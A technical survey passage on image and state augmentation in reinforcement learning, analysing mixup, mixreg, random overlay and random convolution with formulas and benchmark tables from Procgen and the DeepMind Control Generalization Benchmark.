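$$\big\| f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j) - \lambda f(x_i) - (1-\lambda) f(x_j) \big\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\, M\, \| x_i - x_j \|^2$$

Halving the distance between the two transitions cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, so researchers who blend physical states look for pairs that are close together. This rule requires smooth dynamics and fails when, for example, a foot hits the ground between the two states.

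### Consecutive steps

Consecutive transitions are usually close to each other. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Transition*, blended each stored transition with the one that followed it, including the signal that marks the end of an episode. They worked with simulated walking and running robots and used soft actor-critic (SAC) and a similar algorithm, TD3. They aimed to speed up learning on a single task rather than improve play on new levels.

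The method also adjusts the beta distribution's parameter automatically. A second network learns from real transitions to predict the next state, reward and end signal. If its predictions for blended transitions are worse than for real ones by more than a set tolerance, the blends have probably strayed from the true dynamics, and the program lowers the parameter so that each blend stays closer to one of the real transitions. Otherwise it raises the parameter, up to 1. On the one-legged Hopper task the parameter reached 1, so even strong blends of consecutive steps stayed within the tolerance.

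After 200,000 steps, blending consecutive pairs had raised SAC's average score from 5,512 to 8,218 on Cheetah and from 1,029 to 2,767 on the four-legged Ant. Scores on the other two robots nearly doubled. With random pairs, which mixreg uses, SAC did worse on most of the tasks, and on Cheetah it learned more slowly than with no blending.

### Near neighbours

Blending consecutive steps cannot combine experience from different episodes, because the steps always come from the same one. In *Neighborhood Mixup Experience Replay*, Sander, Schwarting and colleagues (2022) searched all the stored experience for neighbours. They rescaled every coordinate of the states and actions to the same spread, found the transitions nearest to each sample, picked one at random and blended it with the sample. To avoid half-finished episodes, they left the sample unblended if either transition ended an episode.

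Their scores for TD3 after 200,000 steps, averaged over four runs, allow a direct comparison of the ways to choose a partner:

| Robot | No blending | Consecutive steps | Random pairs | Single nearest neighbour | Several near neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,005 | 2,834 | 2,361 | 2,651 | 4,347 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,467 | 8,097 | 6,743 | 7,255 | 9,340 |
| Hopper | 3,252 | 3,156 | 2,917 | 3,360 | 3,393 |
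| Swimmer | 131 | 134 | 43 | 111 | 122 |
| Walker2d | 2,236 | 3,087 | 3,340 | 3,372 | 4,611 |

Blending near neighbours beat blending random pairs on all five robots. Choosing among several neighbours also beat always using the nearest one on all five, so some variety is worth a little inaccuracy. Random pairs still beat no blending on three robots, though they ruined performance on Swimmer.

The evidence for mixing near neighbours rather than consecutive steps is weaker. Sander and colleagues removed the automatic adjustment of the beta distribution from their version of Continuous Transition, which may have lowered its scores. With SAC, near neighbours had the highest score on only three of five robots, and the runs varied widely. On Ant, the average was 2,721 with a standard deviation of 1,685.

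*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (2024), on blending experience from two environments with different dynamics, notes that even the nearest neighbour can be far away when data are scarce. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, study agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. They derive a limit on the error that grows with the distance between a transition and its blended version, and therefore blend each state with a neighbour in time or space. Their formula for the weight is a little puzzling because it allows the neighbour a larger share the farther away it is, up to a fixed cap, whereas the error limit would suggest a smaller one.

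### Why images tolerate distant partners

Image classifiers, by contrast, do better when mixup blends random pairs than when it blends similar images. When Zhang and colleagues restricted mixup to each image's 200 nearest neighbours, the error on CIFAR-10 was 5.0%, compared with 4.2% for random pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the success of random blending to the redundancy of images, which contain far more numbers than are needed to describe their contents.

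Redundancy matters because it keeps a blend distinguishable from a real observation. If a robot's position is 2 metres in one state and 8 in another, the even blend is 5 metres. A real robot can also be at 5 metres, so any error in the blended target directly corrupts what the network learns about that position. Two superimposed game frames, by contrast, are recognizable as a blend. The network can often make out both frames, and a strange target for the blend need not spoil its response to a clean frame. PPO's version of mixreg also needs no next state for the blend, whereas Lin and Sander and their colleagues train on blended next states.

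Blending near neighbours would also defeat mixreg's purpose of making the training data more varied. Two Procgen frames with similar pixels usually share a background and often come from the same level a moment apart, so blending them would add almost no variety.

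## Why blending levels might help

Mixreg raises scores on new Procgen levels even though its importance ratio is unsound and many of its blends have no single right action. The blends may work like additional training levels, or the blended targets may make the policy and value function change more gradually from one image to another. Or the overlays may simply be noise that makes the training frames harder to memorize. Wang and colleagues favour the first two explanations and add that mixreg helps the network learn better features.

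### Do blends fill the space between levels?

Wang and colleagues argue that random convolution, cutout and cropping add little variety to the training data because each altered image stays close to its original. They argue that blending frames from different levels adds more, because the blends spread widely between those frames. They support this with a diagram rather than a measurement.

Blending frames from different levels does not create new layouts. If mazes are drawn in pure black and white, a blended pixel is black or white only where both frames agree, and grey everywhere else. A blend without grey would need identical frames, so no weighted average of two or more training mazes is a new maze. Procgen's frames have many colours, so the argument is not exact there, but a blend is extremely unlikely to match a real frame at all 4,096 pixels. The agent sees superimposed frames that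 no level produces. Mixreg also covers only a small part of the space of possible blends because, as *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) notes of mixup, its samples lie on the straight lines that join pairs of training examples.

Random convolution is not local in pixel space either. The random weights average zero, so the output is on average uncorrelated with the input, and the usual scaling keeps its average squared size the same. If black is zero, the squared distance between an image x and its convolved version f(x) is therefore, on average,

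$$\mathbb{E}\,\| f(x) - x \|^2 \approx 2\,\|x\|^2$$

A random convolution typically moves an image at least as far as replacing it with a frame from another level would, because pixel values are never negative, which limits the average distance between two randomly chosen frames. With mixreg's settings, a blend moves the frame with the larger weight only about 17% of the way to its partner (root mean square), so a random convolution moves that frame roughly six times as far as the blend does.

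Pixel distance is a poor measure of useful variety. Wang and colleagues are right that random convolution is local if "local" means that a recoloured frame still shows the same moment in the same level. But a blended frame does not show a new level either. They also suggest that the other perturbations do badly on Procgen because they create an additional mismatch between training and test images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those perturbations are too small.

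Blending levels adds clutter, since the agent has to find its character and the obstacles through a faint image of another level. This may teach it to ignore irrelevant detail. But the added variety is in appearance, and under the Procgen protocols most of the artwork in the test levels is already familiar to the agent.

### Experiments on six games

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on six Procgen games under the hard protocol (500 training levels), with three runs per method. They excluded Chaser, Leaper and BossFight, which have no large generalization gap, and Maze and Heist, where PPO did about as well as a random policy. From the other 11 games they picked six at random: CaveFlyer, Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot. This selection favours games with room for improvement. It also leaves out Maze and Heist, where the main difficulty is the arrangement of walls.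 Those two games would have been a hard test of whether blends can replace new layouts. The paper compares mixreg with PPO on all 16 games, but it gives most of its results as curves rather than tables, so readers can only estimate the size of the gains.

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of training levels, mixreg outscored PPO on new levels across the range. In that sense it raised the effective diversity of the training data, but effective diversity measures only performance on new levels. Wang and colleagues take the result as proof that blending makes the data itself more diverse, though a smoother value function or a well-chosen penalty on the weights would also raise these scores without adding anything resembling a level.

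Mixreg also helped when the network's convolutional layers had two or four times as many channels. In FruitBot the final scores hardly differed, but agents learned faster with mixreg. A wider network generalizes better on Procgen even without mixreg, so the two improvements are at least partly separate. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that after 90 passes over ImageNet, mixup cut the error by 0.2 percentage points for a 50-layer network and by 0.6 for a 101-layer network. A larger network may more easily fit both the blends and the clean images.

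Mixreg improved Rainbow too. Rainbow has no separate policy to smooth, so blending can evidently help through value estimates alone.

The most informative experiment blended the observations as full mixreg does, but kept the training targets of whichever observation had more weight in the blend. If varied images were enough to explain mixreg's benefit, this version should have done about as well as full mixreg. In some of the games it did no better than plain PPO, so mixreg's benefit in those games depends on blending the targets. The blended images may still contribute to the benefit in the other games.

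### A ramp instead of a cliff

Suppose one frame has a value target of 6 and its partner has a target of 2. If the program blends only the images, the target stays at 6 until the second frame has the larger weight and then drops to 2, so the network has to learn an abrupt drop halfway between every such pair. If the program also blends the targets, the target falls linearly from 6 to 2 as the second frame's weight increases.

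Wang and colleagues plotted the value function over blends of three random frames from test levels. The surface was visibly smoother when training had blended the targets as well as the observations. This is close to what the training optimizes for, although the test frames were new. It would be more useful to know how the value function changes between real frames, since blends never occur in the games.

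Theory makes the difference between the ramp and the cliff more precise. For a squared error, like that of a value function, *On Mixup Regularization* shows that faint blending adds approximately this penalty, along with a term for curvature:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \nabla f(\tilde{x}_i) - J_i \big\|^2_{\Sigma_i}$$

Here ∇f is the slope of the network's prediction with respect to each pixel, and Σ_i gives more weight to the directions in which blending changes the image most. J_i is close to the slope that a linear regression of the targets on the images would give. If the program blends only the images, the target does not depend on the partner and J_i is zero. The penalty then flattens the value function, so its output hardly depends on the image. When the program also blends the targets, the penalty pushes the value function toward a linear function of the image, which can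 still give different values to safe and dangerous positions.

Linear interpolation between targets is not always correct. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the correct output is the square of the input. An even blend of the inputs 1 and 3 is 2, and the blended target is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the square of 2 is 4. Mixup therefore pulls a perfectly accurate model away from the correct answer. Linear models do not have this problem. *On Mixup Regularization* proves that mixup leaves the best linear least-squares fit unchanged, so blending can change a value function only by changing how it bends.

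To measure smoothness, Wang and colleagues sampled a million pairs of observations and calculated, for each pair,

$$\frac{\| h(o_i) - h(o_j) \|}{\| o_i - o_j \|}$$

where h(o) is the network's internal summary of the image. The largest ratio is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the summary can change as the image changes. It was smaller with mixreg than with PPO, and they conclude that mixreg learns a smoother policy. That does not quite follow. Halving every number in the summary and doubling the weights of the next layer would halve the ratio without changing a single action. Calculating the ratio for the action probabilities themselves would have been a better test.

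The smoothing is also modest, at least in image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures by up to four brightness steps per pixel, choosing the changes to mislead the classifier most. When they computed the changes in one iteration, the error was 90.7% for an ordinary network and 75.2% for one trained with mixup. Refining the changes over ten iterations raised the errors to 99.9% and 99.6%.

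### Features that transfer

Wang and colleagues also tested whether mixreg's features are useful on new levels. They froze the layers that process the image and trained only the final policy and value layers on the test levels for 60 million steps. The agent with mixreg's features scored much higher than the one without them. Mixreg must therefore have improved the image-processing layers, not just the final ones, in a way that carried over to new levels.

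In a second test, the whole network continued training on the test levels and learned faster than a network trained from scratch. This is weaker evidence for mixreg, since almost any earlier training on the same game should speed up learning. Neither test shows what caused the better features, because diversity, smoothness and noise could all produce them.

### Is it only noise?

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the possible causes more clearly than the Procgen experiments do. They tried each method with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and tried several strengths of noise and label smoothing. Label smoothing gives every wrong class a small share of the label, whatever the image contains. These are the lowest errors:

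| Change to training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.18 |
| Random noise added to the images | 5.04 |
| Label smoothing | 5.02 |
| Images blended within one class | 5.23 |
| Images blended across classes, heavier image's label kept | 5.17 |
| Images blended across classes, with label smoothing | 4.98 |
| Images and labels blended together (mixup) | 4.24 |

Blending two pictures of cats gives a new picture whose label is certainly "cat", so it tests whether new images help by themselves. Such blending did not lower the error. Adding noise to the images or labels lowered it slightly at best, and strong noise raised it to about 7%. Only pairing each blended image with its own blended label lowered the error substantially.

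In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues ran a comparable test in 2026 with simulated robots. They trained agents on a tenth of the usual recordings for 12 tasks and added up the scores. The total was 530 without augmentation, 525 with random noise added to the states, 383 with blends of random pairs and 621 with blends of near neighbours. Noise made little difference overall, while the effect of blending depended on which states were paired. Even random pairs raised a walking robot's score from 41 to 61 in one task, but they cut a running robot's score from 87 to 53 in another. The states were lists of physical measurements, and blending distant examples does more damage to these than to images, so the poor result for random pairs is only weak evidence against mixreg. The noise result is more relevant, because it does not support the idea that any mild disturbance would help.

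On Procgen, adding mixreg further improved an agent that already had a penalty on large weights, which suggests that mixreg does more than keep the weights small. The experiments give the most support to smoothing by blended targets. Noise and cluttered images may also contribute, but the experiments don't show that a blend can substitute for a level that has a new layout.

### How much of mixup's theory carries over

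Regularization discourages a network from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that mixup is approximately ordinary training plus regularization penalties on how sharply the output changes and curves as the input changes. Part of the proof uses the fact that blending two targets in the proportion 0.7 to 0.3 gives the same average gradient as picking the first target with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3.

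This step requires a loss of the form

$$h(f(x)) - y\,f(x)$$

in which the target y appears only in a product with the prediction f(x). The squared error of a value function qualifies, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}f^2 - yf + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

and the last term does not affect training. The result therefore applies to mixreg's value function within a single batch, except where Wang and colleagues' limit on changes in the prediction takes effect.

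The theorem does not apply to mixreg's policy term, because the action from the frame with the larger mixing weight receives the whole blended advantage, so the target is not an average of the two originals. The claim that mixreg smooths the policy therefore rests on experiments. The policy may still benefit indirectly, because it shares its image-processing layers with the value function.

The theory also indicates how the strength of the smoothing depends on α, the parameter of the beta distribution. The main penalties are proportional to

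$$\frac{\alpha}{4\alpha + 2}$$

which is 0.071 at mixreg's setting of 0.2 and 0.167 at α = 1, more than twice as much. When Wang and colleagues tried α = 1, performance fell in certain games, as one would expect if too much smoothing prevents the network from fitting sharp differences between safe and dangerous positions.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the generalization gap, but it applies poorly to reinforcement learning. For a simple class of models, the bound is proportional to √(r/n), where r is the number of directions in which the inputs vary and n is the number of independent training examples. An agent collects millions of frames, but frames from one level share a layout and a background, so they are far from independent. If n is the number of levels, it is only 500, while r can be as high as 12,288 for 64 × 64 colour images. Unless r is far smaller than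 that, the bound is too loose to be useful. It also assumes a fixed source of data, whereas an agent's frames change as its policy improves.

Mixup shifts its training images toward the average image, so *On Mixup Regularization* recommends shifting test images by the same proportion and rescaling the network's output to match. For mixreg, the shift would be about 10%. The correction generally improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR and ImageNet images but reduced it on deliberately corrupted ones. New Procgen levels are somewhere between these two cases, so it is hard to predict whether the correction would help there.

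Training for too long is another known hazard of mixup (*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, 2023). *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes one explanation, which is that the network learns clean features early and later fits the noise in the blended labels. Mixreg is probably less prone to this with PPO, which makes only three passes over each batch before collecting new frames.

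### When a blend looks like something else

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, identified a way blending can do harm, called manifold intrusion. The data manifold is the set of valid images, and intrusion occurs when a blend matches a real example that has a different label. In their illustration, a handwritten 1 blended with a 5 resembles an 8. Mixup labels the blend half 1 and half 5, which contradicts the real 8s in the training set, and the network cannot fit both.

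Guo and colleagues tested mixup on eight image datasets, and it failed to help on four. On the full CIFAR-10 it cut the error from 5.5% to 4.2%, but with only a fifth of the training images the error rose from 7.7% to 7.9%. The error also rose on the reduced version of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. If blends could replace missing examples, one would expect the opposite. Mixup also failed to help on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and on MNIST, where the difference was about five of the 10,000 test images.

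To avoid intrusion, AdaMixUp trains one network to choose the blending proportions for each pair and another to recognize blends that could pass for real images. It beat ordinary training on all eight datasets. On CIFAR-100 its error was 21.0%, compared with 24.8% without the second network, so avoiding intrusion seems to matter. *GenLabel* (2022) tested this more directly by removing only the intruding blends, which raised accuracy on various real datasets. *inversedMixup* (2026) found that intrusion is also widespread in blended text, whatever the proportions.

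Mixing can still work where this problem occurs. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training error, but also proves that mixup does minimize it under fairly mild conditions.

Intrusion would take a slightly different form in a game, because value targets are numbers rather than classes. Suppose one CoinRun frame shows the character on clear ground, another shows it safely in mid-jump over a saw, and both have a value of 8. Any blend of the two then has a target of 8. But if the first frame has more weight, the blend can look like a character standing right beside a faint saw, and a real frame like that might be worth only 3. A network that learns to ignore the faint saw may also become less sensitive to a real saw that has little contrast with its background.

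Such conflicts are probably uncommon in mixreg, because most of its blends are faint and the stronger ones are usually recognizable as two overlaid frames. Small objects are the most likely exception, since a faint saw covers few pixels but can matter more than everything else in the frame. Wang and colleagues did not measure intrusion, but could have done so by checking whether mixreg's value errors on clean frames are largest just before a collision.

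## Blending observations with unrelated photographs

Random overlay blends an observation with a photograph instead of another game frame. The photograph has no associated value or correct action, so the training target stays the same. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the method for simulated robots. Random overlay prepares agents for cluttered backgrounds far better than random convolution does, but it can hide small, important objects.

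### Half game, half photograph

For an observation o and a random photograph ε, the blended image is

$$f(o,\varepsilon) = \lambda o + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The photographs come from Places, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of varied scenes. The mixing coefficient λ is 0.5, so the photograph always has as much weight as the observation. In mixreg, which averages training targets as well as observations, the frame with less weight has an average weight of only 0.10. Random overlay leaves the target unchanged, so if an observation has a value target of 6, every blend of it also has a target of 6.

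Keeping the target works less well when the other image is a game frame. Wang and colleagues tried it on Procgen, and in some games the benefit of blending disappeared. The reason is easiest to see with a linear value function, w·x. Averaged over all photographs, its squared error for a target y is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big(w\cdot f(o,\varepsilon) - y\big)^2 = \big(\lambda\, w\cdot o + (1-\lambda)\, w\cdot\bar\varepsilon - y\big)^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

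where ε̄ is the average photograph and Σ is the covariance of the photographs' pixels. The last term penalizes the value function for responding to whatever varies between photographs, such as skies, trees and buildings, and a robot can safely ignore these. If ε were a game frame, the same penalty would discourage responses to whatever varies between levels, including the positions of saws and enemies. An even blend of two game frames also shows two characters, and the network cannot tell which of them the target belongs to. It can easily learn which half of an overlay is the game.

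Random overlay can hide details the agent needs, and the photograph then no longer counts as mere noise. Suppose a saw differs from the wall behind it by 40 brightness steps out of 255. The blend halves this difference to 20, while a window frame that stands out by 150 steps in the photograph adds an edge of 75. A saw a few pixels wide may disappear, although a robot that fills much of the image stays recognizable.

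When the photograph hides a saw, the network has to give the same value to a dangerous frame and a safe one. As with mixreg's blends, it may become less sensitive to real saws that have little contrast. Only some photographs cause this problem, since others leave the saw visible.

### SODA and its benchmark

Hansen and Wang introduced random overlay as part of SODA (soft data augmentation). SODA learns the task with soft actor-critic on images that it only crops. After every second update, it trains the image-processing layers in a separate step. The network processes an altered image and predicts the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes for the original. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of features, each scaled to length 1. This resembles the feature matching loss in Rand-FM, but a SODA agent never plays on altered images, and its policy and value losses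 never use them.

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, built to test SODA, uses five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies. A two-legged walker must stand in one task and walk in another, a cart must swing up a pole, a cup must catch a ball on a string, and a finger must keep an object spinning. Agents train only with the default appearance. The colour tests randomize the colours of the body, floor and background, and the video tests show natural videos behind the body. The easy video test keeps the floor, while the hard one replaces it with the video too. The colour tests also have an easy and a hard version, but papers now usually report only the hard one. The best possible score is 1,000.

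The bodies and tasks are the same in training and testing, so the benchmark measures only robustness to changes in appearance. Its results also can't be converted into effective diversity, because it has only one training environment and therefore no scores for agents trained on two, ten or a hundred appearances.

### Colour tests and video tests

In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) used a method called SVEA to compare the two perturbations. Strong perturbations can make Q-learning unstable, because altering the next observation changes the training target at random, so SVEA computes its targets from images without them. The critic then learns from an original and an altered copy of each observation, with equal weight. Hu and colleagues show that adding a separate loss for altered images is equivalent to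 ordinary training in which a share of the images, half for SVEA's weights, stays unaltered. The policy learns only from the originals but shares the critic's image-processing layers.

These are average scores over the five tasks, with five runs of each. All the SVEA agents also trained with small random shifts, and the SODA agents with random crops.

| Training method | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
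|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts only | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 | not reported |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 | not reported |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

With SVEA, the two perturbations work about equally well on new colours. Random convolution scored higher in all five tasks, but never by more than 11 points, and each difference was within the spread between runs. On easy video, random overlay scored higher in every task, by between 44 and 212 points. Random convolution even lowered the walker's scores there, to 612 for walking and 795 for standing, compared with 682 and 873 with random shifts alone.

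The way random convolution works explains much of this. It maps identical patches to identical outputs, so a plain background stays plain under every kernel. The agent learns that colours vary, but it never has to ignore irrelevant edges and shapes. Videos are full of these, and blending in photographs adds them to the training images. The photographs also tint whatever they cover, which is probably why random overlay prepares agents for new colours nearly as well as random convolution does.

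The comparison gives random overlay one advantage, because the training photographs and the test videos both show natural scenes. The agents have therefore trained on images similar to the test backgrounds, a situation in which Kirk and colleagues found augmentation especially effective. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the method performs on very different backgrounds, such as the artwork of an unfamiliar game.

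The hard video test is much more difficult, even for agents trained with random overlay. With SVEA, the walker scored 834 for standing but only 377 for walking, and the finger scored 335. A photograph blended at half strength leaves the original floor visible, so an agent can still use the floor to judge its position or speed, but the floor is not visible in the hard test.

How much a perturbation helps also depends on the network. Hansen and colleagues repeated the walking task with a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and learns how they relate to one another. With random shifts alone, the transformer scored 920 in training but 94 on new colours, where the convolutional network scored 520. With SVEA and random convolution, the scores on new colours rose to 877 for the transformer and 760 for the convolutional network. The transformer had more to gain because,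 with shifts alone, it had learned little beyond the training appearance.

### Drawing either perturbation at random

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, from July 2026, applies either random overlay or random convolution to each batch, with equal probability. Its method, T2RD, splits the network's features into task features and appearance features, and gives the policy only the task features. Training pushes the task features to stay the same when the image changes and to predict the next observation's task features.

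The paper tests each perturbation alone on three tasks (spinning the object, swinging up the pole and standing). The average scores are:

| Perturbation used with T2RD | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Random overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Either, with equal probability | 935 | 928 | 818 |

Here random convolution has a clear advantage on colours, unlike in the SVEA experiments. Combining it with blending beats either method alone on all three tests, with the largest gain on hard video, where convolution alone is very weak. This may be because each method changes something the other leaves intact. Blending in a photograph makes the original background faint but doesn't vary its colours, while random convolution varies the colours but adds no clutter. An agent that must handle both cannot rely on the original background in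 either form.

Adding a small share of one perturbation to the other gives much of the benefit of combining them. In the spinning task, the hard-video score rose from 227 with convolution alone to 459 when one batch in ten used photographs, and from 464 with photographs alone to 703 when one batch in ten used convolution. An equal mixture scored 833. Hard-colour scores stayed between 943 and 984 for all the mixtures.

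The combination also helps other methods, so T2RD's separate features are not the only reason it works. When SVEA used both perturbations instead of photographs alone, its hard-video score rose from 335 to 650 for spinning and from 393 to 592 for the pole. SODA also improved on both tasks. However, SGQN learns which pixels matter to the task, and its score for spinning fell from 822 to 746.

T2RD scored highest among the ten methods in nine of 15 combinations of task and test. But it did much worse than SGQN at walking on hard video, scoring 444 to SGQN's 739. SGQN also had the higher average across all five hard-video tasks, 748 to 703. According to the paper, T2RD may also discard useful information when appearance matters to the task, for example when a robot has to recognize terrain by its texture.

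### Does VIGOR depend on its photographs?

Park and colleagues argue that the choice of perturbation in VIGOR matters much less than how training uses it. VIGOR shifts every image, blends half of them with photographs, and adds two consistency losses. The dynamics loss trains the model to predict, from a blended image, the features of unblended images up to three steps later. The encoder loss brings the features of the same image with and without a photograph closer together.

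On six control-suite tasks with seven kinds of visual change, VIGOR averaged 778. TD-MPC2, the planning method it builds on, averaged 599, and the best competitor, SRM, averaged 752. SRM removes random bands of spatial frequencies from the image, which deletes detail of certain sizes. (These scores are not comparable with those above, because the tests also include changes of lighting and camera position.)

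Park and colleagues base their claim on three control-suite tasks, where VIGOR also did well with random convolutions or SRM's masking in place of photographs. But all three versions kept the losses and all three used a strong perturbation, so this experiment cannot separate the two causes. Their other experiments, on two tasks from each simulator, come closer:

| Version of VIGOR | Control suite | Robosuite |
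|---|---|---|
| Complete | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Shifts only, both losses | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Photographs on every image, no shifts, both losses | 399.4 | 148.6 |
| Without the dynamics loss | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Without either loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

In the last row, which removes both losses, the averages on the two simulators are 626.5 and 79.2, exactly the same as plain TD-MPC2's on the same tasks. This version is therefore almost certainly TD-MPC2 itself, with no photographs, so the table has no result for photographs without the losses. Although it scores lower than the version that removes only the photographs, the difference doesn't show what the losses add when photographs are used.

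With its losses and shifts but no photographs, VIGOR gains 64 points over TD-MPC2 on the control suite and 34 on Robosuite, compared with 196 and 159 for the complete method. Without a strong perturbation, the losses therefore produce about a third of the full improvement on the first simulator and a fifth on the second. Random overlay also helped SVEA, which has no separate consistency loss, raising its hard-video average from 139 to 468, though SVEA does not plan with a learned model.

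The choice of strong perturbation also matters, at least for some tests. With random convolution, VIGOR did well when the colours of the body, background or light changed, but its score dropped sharply on video backgrounds. SVEA and T2RD showed the same pattern, and averaging over seven kinds of change partly hides it. The losses help the agent learn from a strong perturbation, but if that perturbation only changes colours, they do not train the agent on new shapes.

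VIGOR performed best on both simulators when half of the images were kept free of photographs, and SVEA's equal weights follow the same principle. Blending every image with a photograph cut VIGOR's control-suite score to 399, far below its score with no photographs, and the results varied enormously. On Robosuite, where the visual changes are more severe, blending every image still beat using shifts alone.

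Park and colleagues also added VIGOR's photographs and losses to DreamerV3, which learns a different kind of model from TD-MPC2. Its average rose from 635 to 768 on the control suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite. The approach therefore works with more than TD-MPC2, but because they added everything at once, the test does not show which part is responsible.

Video backgrounds are the one kind of change on which VIGOR is not at or near the top. On hard video the best method was SimGRL, which uses a shifted form of random overlay. Ordinary overlay may have a loophole here. Many agents receive several successive frames together so that they can judge speed, and as Hu and colleagues note, training applies the same transformation to all of them. The photograph therefore cancels when the network compares two frames:

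$$\tfrac{1}{2}(o_t + \varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}(o_{t-1} + \varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}(o_t - o_{t-1})$$

If the blended photograph stays still between frames, a network can learn to treat whatever moves as the robot, which fails when the background also moves. Shifting the photograph between frames keeps this shortcut from working during training, which may be part of SimGRL's advantage.

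## Comparisons on new levels from the same generator

New levels from the same generator have new layouts but mostly familiar artwork. On these levels, random convolution usually lowers an agent's scores, sometimes drastically. Mixreg raises them modestly, and the size of the gain depends on the PPO baseline. The largest gains have come from methods that move things around the image instead of recolouring it.

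### Eight transformations on three games

Laskin and colleagues tested eight of RAD's transformations on BigFish (a fish grows by eating smaller ones), StarPilot and Jumper (a platform game about finding the way to a goal). They trained each agent for 20 million steps on 100 or 200 easy levels, with three runs per setting. These are the average scores on new levels:

| Transformation | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 | StarPilot, 100 | StarPilot, 200 | Jumper, 100 | Jumper, 200 |
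|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Greyscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mirror image | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Rotation | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Cutout, black | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
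| Cutout, coloured | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Random crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

On BigFish and StarPilot, random convolution with 200 levels scored lower than plain PPO with 100, so its effective diversity was below 100 levels. It scored 1.0 on new BigFish levels, where Keshari measured 0.84 for uniformly random play, so the agent had learned almost nothing that helped on them.

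Cropping had the opposite effect. With 100 training levels, it beat PPO with 200 on BigFish and equalled it on StarPilot, where coloured cutout did better still. Laskin and colleagues conclude that augmentation can be more effective than extra training levels. That is true of these two games with the right transformation, but not of Jumper, where PPO with 200 levels outscored all eight transformations with 200 levels and seven of the eight with 100. They point out that Jumper tests an agent on new maps and probably requires memory. Altering the images provides neither new maps nor memory.

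### All sixteen games

Raileanu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 200 easy levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per method on every Procgen game. They expressed each score as a percentage of PPO's score on the same game, so PPO gets 100.

| Method | Training levels, mean | New levels, mean | New levels, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rand-FM | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
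| DrAC, random choice of transformation | 99.5 | 103.4 | 102.4 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| Prioritized level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| DrAC, crop only | 112.8 | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

Prioritized level replay leaves the images alone and picks the training levels from which the agent has most to learn. UCB-DrAC is DrAC with a rule for picking one of eight transformations before each update. At update t it takes the transformation f with the largest value of

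$$Q_t(f) + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

where Q_t(f) is the average return after recent updates with f, and N_t(f) counts how often the program has picked f so far. The second term gives neglected transformations another chance. In Dodgeball, where the transformations differ greatly, the rule found cropping early. In Ninja it took 15 of the 25 million steps to settle on colour jitter.

The choice of transformation matters a great deal, since picking at random scored only 103.4. But most of the gain comes from cropping, which scored 132.7 without any selection and was the best single transformation in nine games. Even in CoinRun and Jumper, where random convolution was best, the evidence for it is weak, because Raileanu and colleagues picked the best of eight transformations by its score on the test levels. If all eight were equally good, the spread between runs suggests that chance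 alone would put the winner about 0.2 points above the average on CoinRun and 0.3 on Jumper. DrAC's leads over PPO were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The Jumper result also conflicts with Laskin and colleagues' result, where random convolution with 200 levels scored 0.8 points below PPO.

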